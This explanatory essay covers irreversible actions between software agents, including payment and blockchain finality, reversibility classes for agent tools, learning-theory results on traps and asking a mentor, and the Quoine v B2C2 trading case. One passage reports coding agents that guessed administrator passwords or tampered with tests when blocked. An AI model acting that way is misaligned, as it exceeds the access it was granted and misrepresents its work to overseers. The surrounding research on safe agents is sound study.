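# Irreversible actions between AI agents and the loss of later correction

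## What makes an action between agents irreversible

Companies and individuals increasingly use software agents, programs that act on their behalf without approval of each step. An agent may pay an invoice, buy shares or answer a message, and the other party is often a program too. Suppose a company's purchasing agent pays a supplier's agent twice for the same order, and the supplier's agent immediately spends the money on new stock. When the purchasing agent finds the error a minute later, it can correct its own records, but it cannot recover the money alone, because the money now belongs to a third company that sold the stock in good faith.

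The sender of an ordinary bank transfer cannot always undo it, even with no AI involved. Nacha writes the rules for ACH, the American network that carries payroll, bills and other transfers between banks. A sender who pays twice by mistake can send a reversal within five banking days of settlement, but according to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), the receiving bank has no obligation to process it and may return it if the account no longer holds enough money. The Clearing House's *Payments Pulse* (2021) answered a bank whose customer had sent duplicate payments and then a reversal, which came back for insufficient funds. It advised that the customer could try again within the same five days.

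An action between agents is irreversible when nobody involved can restore the earlier state at an acceptable cost. Restoration means returning the affected state to what it was before the action. The undo window is the time after an action during which somebody can still stop it or restore the earlier state. Compensation leaves the changed state in place and makes up for the loss, for instance with a refund or a credit on the next order, and it may be possible even when the action is irreversible.

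### Three conditions for putting things back

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The actor must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. And no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first requirement without meeting the other two.

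Whether an agent can undo an action can depend on what a second agent does before the correction. For example, a shop's agent might list an item at $10 instead of $100 and correct the listing a minute later. If nobody looked in that minute, the correction restores everything. If a buyer's agent read the price, the shop cannot take that information back. If the buyer's agent also ordered the item and resold it to a customer, both the buyer and the customer hold commitments based on the wrong price.

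All three versions have the same listing and backup, but they differ in the buyer's order book and the buyer's contract with its customer. The shop's agent has no copy of those and no right to change them, so once the third condition fails, the first two tend to fail too. The failure also happens faster when the buyer is automated, because a program that checks the listing every second will read the wrong price almost at once, while a human buyer may not look for an hour.

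*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents (agents built on a language model or another learned model) that keep memory between tasks, also notes that agents often cannot literally undo payments and sent messages because they do not own them. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any rollback mechanism. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for supervising agents that operate ordinary applications. The paper acknowledges that the interface's restore function cannot roll back other companies' software.

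### Five classes of reversibility

Real actions meet the three conditions to different degrees. Waghmare and Sufi sort them into five classes to decide when an AI agent should stop and ask for approval. They applied this scale to 536 tools on 20 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside software. A tool is a single operation that the agent can call, such as reading a file or creating a payment. In the wording below, "principal" means the actor whose ability to recover is in question.

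| Class | Name | Recovery criterion in the specification | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | "No external state change within the declared effect boundary" | 333 |
| R1 | Restorable | "Prior state is recorded, writable by the principal and unobserved outside its control" | 31 |
| R2 | Compensable | Some known follow-up action leads to "an accepted equivalent state at a bounded, knowable cost" | 18 |
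| R3 | Hard to recover | "Recovery requires a human, outside process or unbounded effort"; includes changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state | 39 |
| R4 | Irreversible | "Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction or another consequence that cannot be recalled or compensated" | 115 |

Most of the tools change nothing. Of the 203 that do, 115 are in R4, and only 49 are in the two classes where the actor can restore the old state or make amends at a known price. The count is cautious because each tool is classed by its worst effect. It also counts kinds of tool, so it doesn't measure how often agents use each one.

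R4 is narrower than the ordinary sense of "irreversible" because it also requires that compensation fail. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar scale with four classes (idempotent, reversible, compensable, irreversible) and counts a sent email as compensable, since a correction can follow it. Waghmare and Sufi instead put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. Which classification is right depends on what the email contains, because a correction repairs nearly all the harm from a wrong meeting time but none of the harm from disclosing a customer's medical history.

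The labels deserve less trust than the scale. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with AI assistance, and Sufi alone did the human check, reviewing 150 tools and rating 148. For 139 of those, Sufi approved an AI's proposals in batches. Even so, the ratings matched the draft labels for only 75 tools. Sufi put 67 tools in a higher class, meaning harder to reverse, and six in a lower one. The sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, so the match rate is not an error rate for the whole list.

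Agreement was lowest for the restorable class, R1. Of the 31 tools with that label, Sufi kept only one in the class. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might observe a change (the third condition) and who could carry out the recovery (the second). This is not very surprising, because a tool's documentation usually mentions an undo command if there is one, but it can't specify who else will be watching when the agent uses the tool.

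### When undoing a mistake destroys someone else's work

The recovery experiments in the same paper are stronger evidence, because Waghmare and Sufi carried out the operations and checked what was restored. In the file experiment, a program saved a copy of a text file and then edited the original. In some trials a second writer then changed a different paragraph, and in others the same line. The experimenters then tried three ways of undoing the program's edit.

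Restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work every time. Restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since did no damage but also undid nothing. A three-way merge, which uses the saved copy to work out who changed what, removed the program's edit and kept the second writer's paragraph. Where both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

The database result is more striking. A program created a table in SQLite, a small database system, and another writer added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state and destroyed the row, so a test that compared "before" with "after" would have reported a perfect recovery. In Git, a system that programmers use to track versions of their files, the outcome was odder still. The program saved a version, a contributor saved another on top of it, and the usual command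 for undoing the program's version took the contributor's out of the history and left the program's in. (The contributor's file did survive on disk.)

Waghmare and Sufi ran small tests in which they picked the scenarios, wrote the files themselves and always let the second writer finish before the undo began, so the results can't be used to estimate failure rates. But a few counterexamples are enough to show that restoring the earlier state is sometimes the wrong correction. After a second agent has built on a mistake, repairing the damage is a different goal from restoring the earlier state, and a perfect backup helps only with restoring.

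### Irreversible for whom, until when, at what cost

Whether an action is irreversible depends on who is trying to reverse it. Under a rule that Nacha describes, a sending bank may ask for a transfer back for any reason, but the receiving bank may refuse and only has to answer the sending bank within ten banking days. The payment is therefore irreversible for the sender, although the receiver can easily reverse it by sending the money back. Sometimes only a third party can reverse an action. For example, the operator of an exchange may be able to cancel a trade that neither trading program could withdraw.

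Time matters as much. A sender has up to five banking days to reverse an ACH payment, but in practice only until the receiver empties the account. Nacha also allows reversals only for listed errors, such as a duplicate payment, a wrong receiver or a wrong amount, so a correctly delivered payment for something the agent should never have bought does not qualify. Faster systems leave almost no time for reversal. The Federal Reserve opened its instant payment service, FedNow, in July 2023, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* state that receivers can use the money within seconds, at any hour. Visions Federal Credit Union, in *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account number?*, warns customers that such payments are final and that it cannot guarantee recovery.

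Zhai and colleagues count an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensating would take a prohibitive amount of resources, so irreversibility is a matter of degree. They argue that an agent's flexibility can never exceed its reversibility. If the user changes the instructions halfway through a task, even a better planner cannot unsend an email or pull back a settled payment. The proof is short because the result follows from the definitions, so it clarifies the problem more than it discovers anything. It does point to a practical remedy, which is to change the agent's tools or leave the irreversible steps until last.

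Their measure of how exposed a task is, the reversibility ratio, is less convincing:

ρ(T) = (available tools that are idempotent or reversible) ÷ (all available tools)

"Idempotent" here covers tools that leave the outside world unchanged. The paper uses the ratio ρ to derive that a run of *n* actions contains, on average, at least (1 − ρ)·*n* actions that cause an unavoidable loss if the user's wishes change. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent with nine reading tools and one payment tool has a ratio of 0.9. For a run of 500 actions, the formula gives an average of at least 50 such actions, yet the agent may read 499 pages and pay once. The ratio also doesn't reflect the size of that payment.

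### Four kinds of action, and when each becomes final

The cases involve four kinds of action: settled payments, executed smart contracts, physical movements and disclosures.

In payments and trades, settlement finality is the point after which nobody can revoke the transfer under the rules of the system that carries it. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012) apply to institutions that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets. The standards define final settlement as an "irrevocable and unconditional transfer", or the discharge of an obligation, that occurs at a legally defined moment. They also require an earlier deadline, after which a participant may no longer withdraw an unsettled instruction. A program that finds its error after this deadline but before settlement cannot withdraw the instruction, even though no money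 has moved.

Regulators want payments to be final because, if participants could withdraw them late in the day, others who had counted on the money would be short. In the opening example, finality protects the company that sold stock to the supplier's agent.

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers keep in sync. It runs exactly as written when called, and it can hold and move funds. *Introduction to smart contracts*, in the documentation of the Ethereum blockchain, cites Nick Szabo's comparison of a smart contract to a vending machine. Given the right money and selection, the machine dispenses the snack, and no clerk checks whether the buyer pressed the wrong button. The documentation calls interactions with a smart contract irreversible. The record of an interaction can't be reversed, but a programmer can write a refund rule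 into the contract beforehand.

*Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, from the same documentation, describes how a transaction on Ethereum becomes final. A user, or the user's program, signs the transaction and sends it to a computer in the network. That computer checks it and adds it to the mempool, the public queue of unconfirmed transactions. Validators are participants who have deposited ("staked") ether, Ethereum's currency, as security. Every 12 seconds the network picks one validator at random to build the next block from the waiting transactions. Other validators rerun the transactions and vote on the block, and a transaction in an accepted block counts as confirmed.

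An Ethereum block becomes final only after validators with at least two-thirds of the staked ether back successive checkpoints, which are 6.4 minutes apart. Cyfrin Updraft's *the lifecycle of a transaction*, a lesson for blockchain developers, gives the typical wait as two such periods, or about 13 minutes. An attacker could still reverse a finalized block, but would have to sacrifice at least a third of all staked ether, so "irreversible" here means enormously expensive to reverse.

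Ethereum has worked this way only since September 2022. Before that it used proof of work, in which computers competed through heavy calculation to add blocks. Transactions did not become final at a fixed moment. Each further block made a reversal more expensive, and recipients decided how many blocks to wait for. The Ethereum cases of 2016 and March 2020 date from that period.

Because the mempool is public, other programs can read a transaction and respond to it while it is still waiting. The third condition for restoration can thus fail before the action has even taken effect. (Some senders avoid this by passing transactions directly to specialist block builders.)

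The ledger and the law can also differ on what is final. CPMI-IOSCO's *Application of the Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures to stablecoin arrangements* (2022) is guidance from two international bodies of financial authorities on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. Under this guidance, operators of large stablecoin systems should prevent any misalignment between the state of the ledger and legal finality. For example, a court may rule that stolen tokens still belong to the victim, but the tokens will stay in the thief's account until someone with the technical power to move them does so.

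Correcting a record cannot undo a physical movement. A satellite that has swerved to avoid another can often return to its old orbit, but it cannot recover the propellant it used. If the other satellite has also moved, going back may recreate the danger. Waghmare and Sufi place physical changes in R3, which seems a fair default for a swerve but too mild for a collision.

Breaking the third condition alone makes a disclosure irreversible. Even if the sender has a full copy of everything and the right to delete the message, the recipient still has the information. Waghmare and Sufi therefore don't let a backup or local setting lower the class of a disclosure. But they make an exception that is hard to reconcile with their third condition. If a change to a file or calendar automatically sends a notice as a by-product, they disregard the notice and class the change by whether the actor can restore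 the file or calendar. The notice may do little harm if a busy colleague receives it, but a program may act on it within a second.

### What older programs can teach about AI agents

Most of the early cases concern rule-based programs, not AI. These programs followed rules written in advance and did not learn as they ran. The evidence about how receiving systems handle instructions still applies to AI agents almost unchanged, because a bank or a blockchain processes a valid instruction the same way whatever kind of program sent it. If a trading program in 2010 could not withdraw a completed trade, an AI agent under the same exchange rules could not either.

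The comparison with rule-based programs holds much less well for how mistakes arise. A rule-based program usually fails because someone chose a bad rule or didn't anticipate a situation, and it fails the same way each time that situation occurs. An AI agent is less predictable, and a single agent may read mail, move money and publish text. But it can in principle recognise that a price is absurd, which a rule-based program can't do unless someone wrote a check for it.

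Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *ACRFence* that returning an AI agent to an earlier saved state does not undo its effects on outside systems. They also found that the agent may word its request differently when it retries, so that a service treats the repeat as a new order.

Learning is probably the largest difference between AI agents and rule-based programs. When a rule-based program lost money, its owner could study the loss and rewrite the code. An AI agent may be able to change its own behaviour after a mistake, through further training or notes it keeps. But it needs enough money, access and trust left after the mistake to try again. Some mistakes lead to what learning theorists call a trap, a state the agent can never leave and in which it does worse from then on.

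## Why learning by trial and error needs mistakes that can be undone

Feedback improves an agent only if the agent, or another like it, can still act on the lesson. A purchasing agent that pays a fraudulent supplier learns that it should have checked the supplier's account details, but if the payment emptied its own account, it has no money left to make another purchase and apply the lesson.

Learning theorists define regret as how much less reward an agent gets while learning than an agent that acted well from the start. Every learner has some regret because it makes mistakes before it knows better, so theorists mostly care about how fast the total grows. If it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and they say the agent has learned.

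### The same lesson at two prices

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions in each of 1,000 rounds. One action gives a reward of 1 each round and the other gives 0, but nobody knows which is which. The agent can do no better than pick its first action at random. Once it sees the reward, it knows for certain which action is better.

If the agent can switch, a wrong first choice adds 1 to its regret. That happens half the time, so the expected total regret is 0.5, even over a million rounds.

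Now suppose that a wrong choice permanently locks the reward at 0. The agent gets the same information at the same moment, but a wrong first choice loses the full 1,000, so the expected regret is 500. Over a million rounds, the expected regret would be 500,000. The average stays at 0.5 per round however long the agent continues.

The locked state is a trap, which *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines as a state that forces regret to grow in proportion to time. The paper gives nearly the same example. An agent receives a reward of 1 each round as long as it takes action *a*, but taking *b* once moves it permanently to a state where the reward is always 0. In a second environment, the two actions swap roles. Whether an algorithm favours *a*, favours *b* or chooses by coin toss, its regret will grow in proportion to time in at least one of the two environments.

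*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that avoids an untried action may miss Heaven, but trying it may lead to Hell.

Real traps usually leave some correction possible. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes a common kind, in which an early irreversible action in a long task reduces the corrections available later. The harm from the mistake then includes everything the agent can no longer do well.

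### How most of the theory avoids traps

Most guarantees for learning agents assume that there are no traps, meaning states from which the agent can't recover. One common assumption is that the environment is "communicating", which means that an agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. The agent can then always recover from a mistake, given enough time. Another common assumption is that the agent returns to the start after each episode. This is true of a chess program, which begins every game with a full set of pieces, but not of a payment agent, whose balance carries over from one day to the next.

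Some researchers change the measure instead and compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current position. By that measure, an agent in Hell is performing perfectly, because no other action there would earn it more. Kosoy points out that algorithms with this kind of guarantee across a broad enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random.

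Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a more general result. They considered agents that are sure to end up acting as well as possible from wherever they are, in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. An agent can only have that guarantee if it never stops testing possibilities. With probability 1, it therefore ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer reach a state in which it would be destroyed. (A capable agent in the real world can normally do itself harm, so losing that ability implies losing many others.)

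The proof assumes that no course of action brings nearly maximal reward forever. It also concerns unlimited time, so it can't be used to predict when a particular agent will fail. It covers only agents that rule out nothing in advance. An agent that already knows something about its environment can skip some experiments, so the result is better evidence against unlimited curiosity than against learning agents in general.

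### What a mentor makes possible

An agent can also learn about an action without taking it, by asking someone who knows. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied an agent that has a mentor. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff for a round is the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and its regret is the mentor's chance minus its own. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

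A mentor would be little help if the agent had to ask about every new situation. The paper therefore assumes "local generalization": an action that the mentor would take in one situation is almost as good in a similar one. In symbols,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here x and x′ are two situations written as lists of numbers, m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Using the mentor's action for x′ in situation x adds a risk of at most a constant L times the distance between the situations. If the mentor would pay a $100 invoice from a regular supplier, paying a $105 invoice from the same supplier is probably fine too, but the agent has learned very little about a first invoice from a stranger.

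The first result is that, even with these two advantages, the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1 if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This means that, in the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the range of situations into many sections. In each section one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help in the next. The agent has to guess in every section it hasn't asked about. Each wrong guess carries a tiny risk, but the risks add up. For example, with a million rounds, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and 1,000 chances to ask, the agent will guess wrong in roughly 450,000 rounds, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each time. Its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

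The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that is simple enough to learn. The technical condition is either a finite "Littlestone dimension", or a finite "VC dimension" together with situations that don't cluster too tightly. Both dimensions measure how easily a set of possible patterns could fit arbitrary answers. The agent learns the pattern from a sample of questions, follows its best guess in familiar situations and asks in unfamiliar ones. Learning limits how many wrong guesses it makes, and each does limited harm because the agent guesses only in familiar situations. As the number of rounds grows, both its regret and the share of rounds in which it asks go to zero.

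An owner wants an agent to do useful work as well as avoid catastrophe, and an agent could avoid every wrong payment by paying no invoices. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to an agent that must also earn reward, in an environment with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. They measure regret by running the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting point and comparing what each earns. If the agent goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven, this measure correctly counts a loss in every later round. They prove that the agent's total regret and the number of questions it asks both still grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

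### What the help costs

The guarantee is expensive. In the 2025 paper the limit on the number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and *n* is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Regret grows at about the same rate. For a million rounds, leaving out constants and smaller factors, the formula gives:

| Numbers describing a situation (*n*) | Questions in a million rounds | Share of rounds |
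|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 934,000 | 93% |

With *n* = 10, the agent would have to play 10²² rounds before the share fell to a tenth. These are upper limits, and a real agent might need far fewer questions, particularly if it started with some data. But Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has.

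Kosoy's earlier method needs fewer questions. The agent hands some decisions to an advisor, and the number of these decisions grows only as the fourth root of the planning horizon, which is about 32 for a horizon of a million rounds. The agent can outperform its advisor, provided that the advisor never enters a trap and has some chance of taking the best action. The agent has less to ask about because it starts with a lot of knowledge. Kosoy assumes a finite number of states and a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, one of which is true.

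### Whether AI agents ask

A mentor can't help an agent that acts without asking, as AI agents often do. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), researchers replaced task descriptions with rows of x's and told language models they could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol still took an ordinary action in 81.3% of its responses in a simulated household, 36.7% in a simulated science laboratory and 94.6% in a simulated shop. Some of these may have been sensible guesses, because the model could still see its earlier actions.

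Agents seem to behave more safely when they have an easy way to ask a human for help. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) reports that some coding agents guessed administrator passwords or tampered with the tests after gathering enough evidence to see that a barrier blocked every legitimate repair. When the researchers added a tool for handing the task to a human, the share of runs with such unsafe requests fell from 3.89% to 0.68%, across 4,271 pairs of runs.

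In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a separate program to guide an agent's choice between asking, searching, acting reversibly and acting irreversibly. For training data, they copied the saved state of a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and tried every permitted option from each copy, which gave 3,115 outcomes. The program modestly raised the agent's overall benchmark score, by up to 0.0575. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a related method that restores the environment after an error while the agent keeps what it learned.

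For an agent working alone this is close to ideal, because the mistake is undone and the agent keeps what it learned. But both methods need an environment that can be saved and reloaded, which isn't possible with a real supplier. An agent can practise on simulated suppliers, though what it learns will only be as good as the simulation.

### Low stakes and catastrophes

Many people who supervise AI systems expect to correct them by retraining. In *low stakes alignment*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asks when that is enough. He splits the problem of making AI systems act as intended into "low stakes" and "handling catastrophes". A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only the average matters over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If the system starts to behave badly, its overseers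 can then correct it before it does anything irreversibly bad.

Christiano also gives a formal version. Over T decisions, the system's total result should fall short of a well-behaved system's by no more than roughly

ρ · k · √T

where ρ is the most that a single decision can matter, counting its later consequences, and k is the delay, in decisions, before training on new data takes effect. The product ρ·k is roughly the damage that the system can do before anyone corrects it. (Theorists can prove a bound like this for simple learning problems. For neural networks Christiano argues only that something similar is likely.)

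In the worked example with a correctable choice, ρ and k are both 1, so the formula allows a loss of about 32 out of a possible 1,000. With the lock, ρ is 1,000 and the formula allows a loss of about 32,000. That is more than the agent could lose, so the guarantee puts no useful limit on the loss.

The stakes therefore depend on spending limits and the speed of review as much as on the AI model. Suppose a purchasing agent makes 200 purchases between reviews. It can waste at most $10,000 before somebody steps in if each purchase is limited to $50, but up to $10 million if the limit is $50,000.

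Christiano thinks low-stakes situations can still be unsafe. A situation can also get worse through many small steps that humans don't understand. They might have been able to reverse any one of those steps at the time, but that doesn't help if nobody saw a reason to.

### When the other party remembers

When there is a second agent, the trap can be in that agent's memory. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) gives an example with two players, Alice and Bob, who meet repeatedly. The table shows what Alice earns in a round.

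| | Bob plays b1 | Bob plays b2 | Bob plays b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays a1** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Alice plays a2** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Bob follows one of two rules. Under the first, he plays b1 until Alice first plays a2, then switches to b3 forever. Under the second, he plays b2 until she first plays a1, then switches to b3 forever. If Alice knew his rule, she could earn 2 a round indefinitely. She doesn't, so her first move is a coin toss, and if she gets it wrong, she can never earn more than 1 a round again. The best average she can guarantee is 1.5 a round.

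This is the locked version of the worked example with a milder penalty, except that Bob would still play b3 even if Alice restored every record she owns to its earlier state. Loftin and Oliehoek concede that such an unforgiving partner may seem unrealistic. They still think it reasonable to imagine an agent that falls back on a safe but worse strategy after its partner behaves unexpectedly. A supplier's agent would do this if it permanently required payment in advance after one failed payment.

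Loftin and Oliehoek's main theorem shows that no learning algorithm can guarantee Alice as much as the best steady action would have earned her, even when Bob is forgiving, meaning that his long-run response to any steady action is the same whatever she did before. If she eventually settles on one action, she may do so before discovering that Bob would have rewarded another. If she never stops experimenting, she may never stick with an action for as long as Bob requires. This Bob is designed to defeat Alice's particular algorithm, and in some cases no computer could run his strategy. The theorem therefore limits what anyone can guarantee, and agents may often do better against ordinary partners.

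Asking a mentor also works less well here, because the mentor may not know the other agent. An experienced buyer may understand the company's needs well but not know how a supplier's agent behaves. Two suppliers' agents may send identical quotes but respond differently to a late cancellation. The two situations look the same to the buyer, so an answer that was right for one supplier can be badly wrong for the other. Local generalization then fails unless the description of the situation includes the rule the other agent follows, which is usually hidden.

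The guarantees in both of Plaut and colleagues' papers are also relative to the mentor, so if the mentor would have entered a trap, the agent can enter it too with no regret. Kosoy requires an advisor who never enters traps, and it's hard to see who could promise that about an unfamiliar counterpart.

One agent's experiment can also remove options for agents that had no part in it. Suppose the purchasing agents of ten companies use the same supplier, and one agent tests whether it can cancel orders at the last minute. The supplier responds by refusing all automated orders. With the numbers from the worked example, locking out all ten agents has an expected cost of 5,000, although only one of them chose to run the test.

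### When the loser is ruined and everyone else learns

An agent in a trap can't use what it has learned, but other agents can, and that may be enough for the group as a whole. Take ten agents again, each with its own copy of the locked problem, where the same action is the good one in every copy. One agent goes first while the other nine wait a round and watch. The first agent's expected loss is 500, and the nine lose 1 each by waiting, so the total is 509 instead of 5,000. With a thousand agents the total would be 1,499, or about 1.5 each, which is almost as low as if their mistakes could be undone.

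Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk, makes this argument about air travel in *Antifragile*. In a passage quoted in *Book Review* (2013), he notes that there are hundreds of thousands of flights a year and that a crash in one plane does not involve the others. Farnam Street, a website that summarises books, adds that investigators examine each crash thoroughly and eliminate its cause. This benefits later passengers, though not those on the plane that crashed.

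This is a serious objection to treating every trap as a failure of learning, and it holds for aviation. But it depends on conditions that interactions between software agents may not meet.

There must be many similar cases still to come, because a lesson is useless if the situation never returns. Payments and trades recur in enormous numbers, which favours the objection. But the other parties in these dealings adapt, unlike the weather, which stays the same after a crash investigation. A thief who has lost one opening will look for another.

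The losses must also stay local. Pearson writes in notes on the same book that each plane crash makes the next one less likely, while each bank crash makes the next one more likely. Copies of a single AI model are a particular worry. If a thousand copies face the locked problem at once and all pick the same action, there is an even chance that all of them are ruined. The expected loss is 500,000, and no copy has seen another act first. But if one copy fails well before the others act, the developer may be able to correct the rest with a single update, which is far quicker than retraining a thousand pilots.

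Learning from a mistake also requires finding its cause. An AI agent may not repeat its mistake when investigators run it again, so they depend on what the agent recorded the first time. They also need the agent's owner to admit the failure, and a company may prefer not to if it could lose customers. Failures on a public blockchain are harder to hide. After heavy losses in March 2020, the users of MakerDAO, a lending system on Ethereum, changed its auction rules.

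Even where all of this holds, what the group learns doesn't make up for the loss to the agent that acted first. In the ten-agent example, that agent bears 500 of the expected loss of 509. Unless the others agree to share the loss, each agent would rather go second, which is one reason waiting can be valuable.

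## Automated trades at absurd prices, and who was allowed to cancel them

Exchange operators can sometimes cancel trades that the traders cannot. In 2017 the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine cancelled a set of disputed trades and lost in court for doing so. American stock exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the crash of 6 May 2010. In 2012 they left nearly all of one broker's mistaken trades in place, and the broker lost over $460 million. The programs that caused these incidents were all rule-based, not AI.

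### How a changed password led to a price of 10 bitcoin

Quoine ran a trading platform in Singapore and was its main market maker. A market maker continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and profits from the gap between the two prices. Quoine's Quoter Program collected prices from other exchanges and used them to place orders. Quoine's chief technology officer, Mario Lozada, estimated that the company did about 98% of the market making on the platform.

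According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine changed the passwords for several critical systems on 13 April 2017 but forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter Program. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Nobody received an error message, because the setting that triggered them was off. Over the next six days, other traders used up the remaining orders.

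The shortage of orders mattered to two customers, the trading firm Pulsar and a trader named Yu Tomita, who had borrowed ether from Quoine. The platform constantly checked whether borrowers could repay, using this formula:

profit or loss = amount borrowed × (opening price − price of closing now)

The platform calculated the closing price by simulating buying the ether back from those selling it on the platform at that moment. Suppose a borrower owed 300 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate of 0.04 bitcoin per ether. If the only remaining sellers asked 0.08, the platform would put the cost of repaying at 24 bitcoin, even though the price of ether hadn't changed elsewhere. Late on 19 April, the platform calculated that Pulsar and Tomita might be unable to repay, and it automatically bought ether for them using market orders, which accept the best available price, however bad it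 is.

The orders took the remaining offers at rising prices until they reached those of B2C2, an English trading firm. B2C2's software normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the platform. Maxime Boonen, the firm's co-founder, had foreseen that the program might have too few orders to work from and fail, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, having earlier tried a much higher figure and then 50. The software apparently placed orders at the fallback price quite regularly, and in normal conditions nobody took them.

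That night no better offers were available. B2C2's program sold ether in 13 trades at 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate. (The Singapore International Commercial Court's trial judgment, *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), reports seven trades with the same totals.) The platform took 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate, from B2C2's account and credited the account with 3,092 bitcoin. Most of that came from Pulsar, which owned only about 13.5 bitcoin. The platform did not check whether a borrower could cover a forced trade, so it recorded a negative balance.

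### Easy to reverse, and forbidden by contract

At 6.15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Pulsar was also pressing Quoine to act. Lozada cancelled all the trades that day and restored the balances.

Reversing the trades was technically simple. The bitcoin in B2C2's account was an entry in Quoine's own database, and Lozada testified that the entries did not have to match the coins Quoine actually held. Quoine had a record of the earlier balance and could restore it, but B2C2's software had already acted on the new one. B2C2 traded on 15 exchanges and managed its holdings across all of them. Before the reversal, it had sold slightly under a third of the new bitcoin, roughly 1,000, on nine other exchanges. Quoine could not undo those sales when it removed the bitcoin from B2C2's account.

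The reversal also broke Quoine's contract with B2C2. Quoine's terms stated that once the platform had filled an order and notified the customer, "such an action is irreversible". Quoine argued that this bound only its customers. All five appeal judges disagreed, because the clause was not limited to customers and the sentences around it plainly covered Quoine too.

Quoine also relied on a risk statement it had posted on its website on 22 March, which warned that it might cancel trades based on an "aberrant value". The court held that Quoine could not change the contract by posting a page without alerting anyone to the new term. A majority of four of the five judges added that the statement would not have helped Quoine anyway, because both programs had placed exactly the orders they were written to place. They also thought it would be wrong for Quoine to check whether other people's trades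 were reasonable and cancel those that were not. That worry has some force, because Quoine was not neutral. It had lent the ether to the losing side, and its own mistake had started the trouble.

### What the programmer knew

Quoine's main remaining argument was that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, if one side is mistaken about a basic term such as the price and the other side actually knows it, the contract is void. If the other side didn't know but ought to have, a court may set the contract aside only if that side also behaved unconscionably.

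These rules assume that someone was there to notice the mistake. Nobody on either side knew about the trades until they had happened, so the majority looked instead at Boonen, who wrote the program. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such mistakes. They would also count anything he learned between writing the program and the trades.

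On the evidence, Boonen had set the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 from very unusual market events. He hadn't considered forced purchases by borrowers, and he didn't know about the failure at Quoine. The majority said that he would have had to foresee a "perfect storm". They also found that the buyers' mistake was the wrong kind to void the contract, because the buyers had wrongly assumed that the platform would work rather than misunderstood a term. The majority compared this to someone who accepts a bad offer because they believed a third person's lie. The contract stands if the person who made the offer didn't know about the lie.

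The legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had criticised the trial judge's similar approach, arguing that it was unrealistic to expect a programmer to know about a future mistake. The majority answered that the programmer need only have had the type of mistake in mind, not its details. This makes the test workable, but it still favours people who think little about what their programs might do. A programmer who carefully considers how anyone could come to pay 250 times the market price may conclude that only an error would explain it. The test is less likely to count against one who never considers the question, although the words "ought to have known" limit this advantage.

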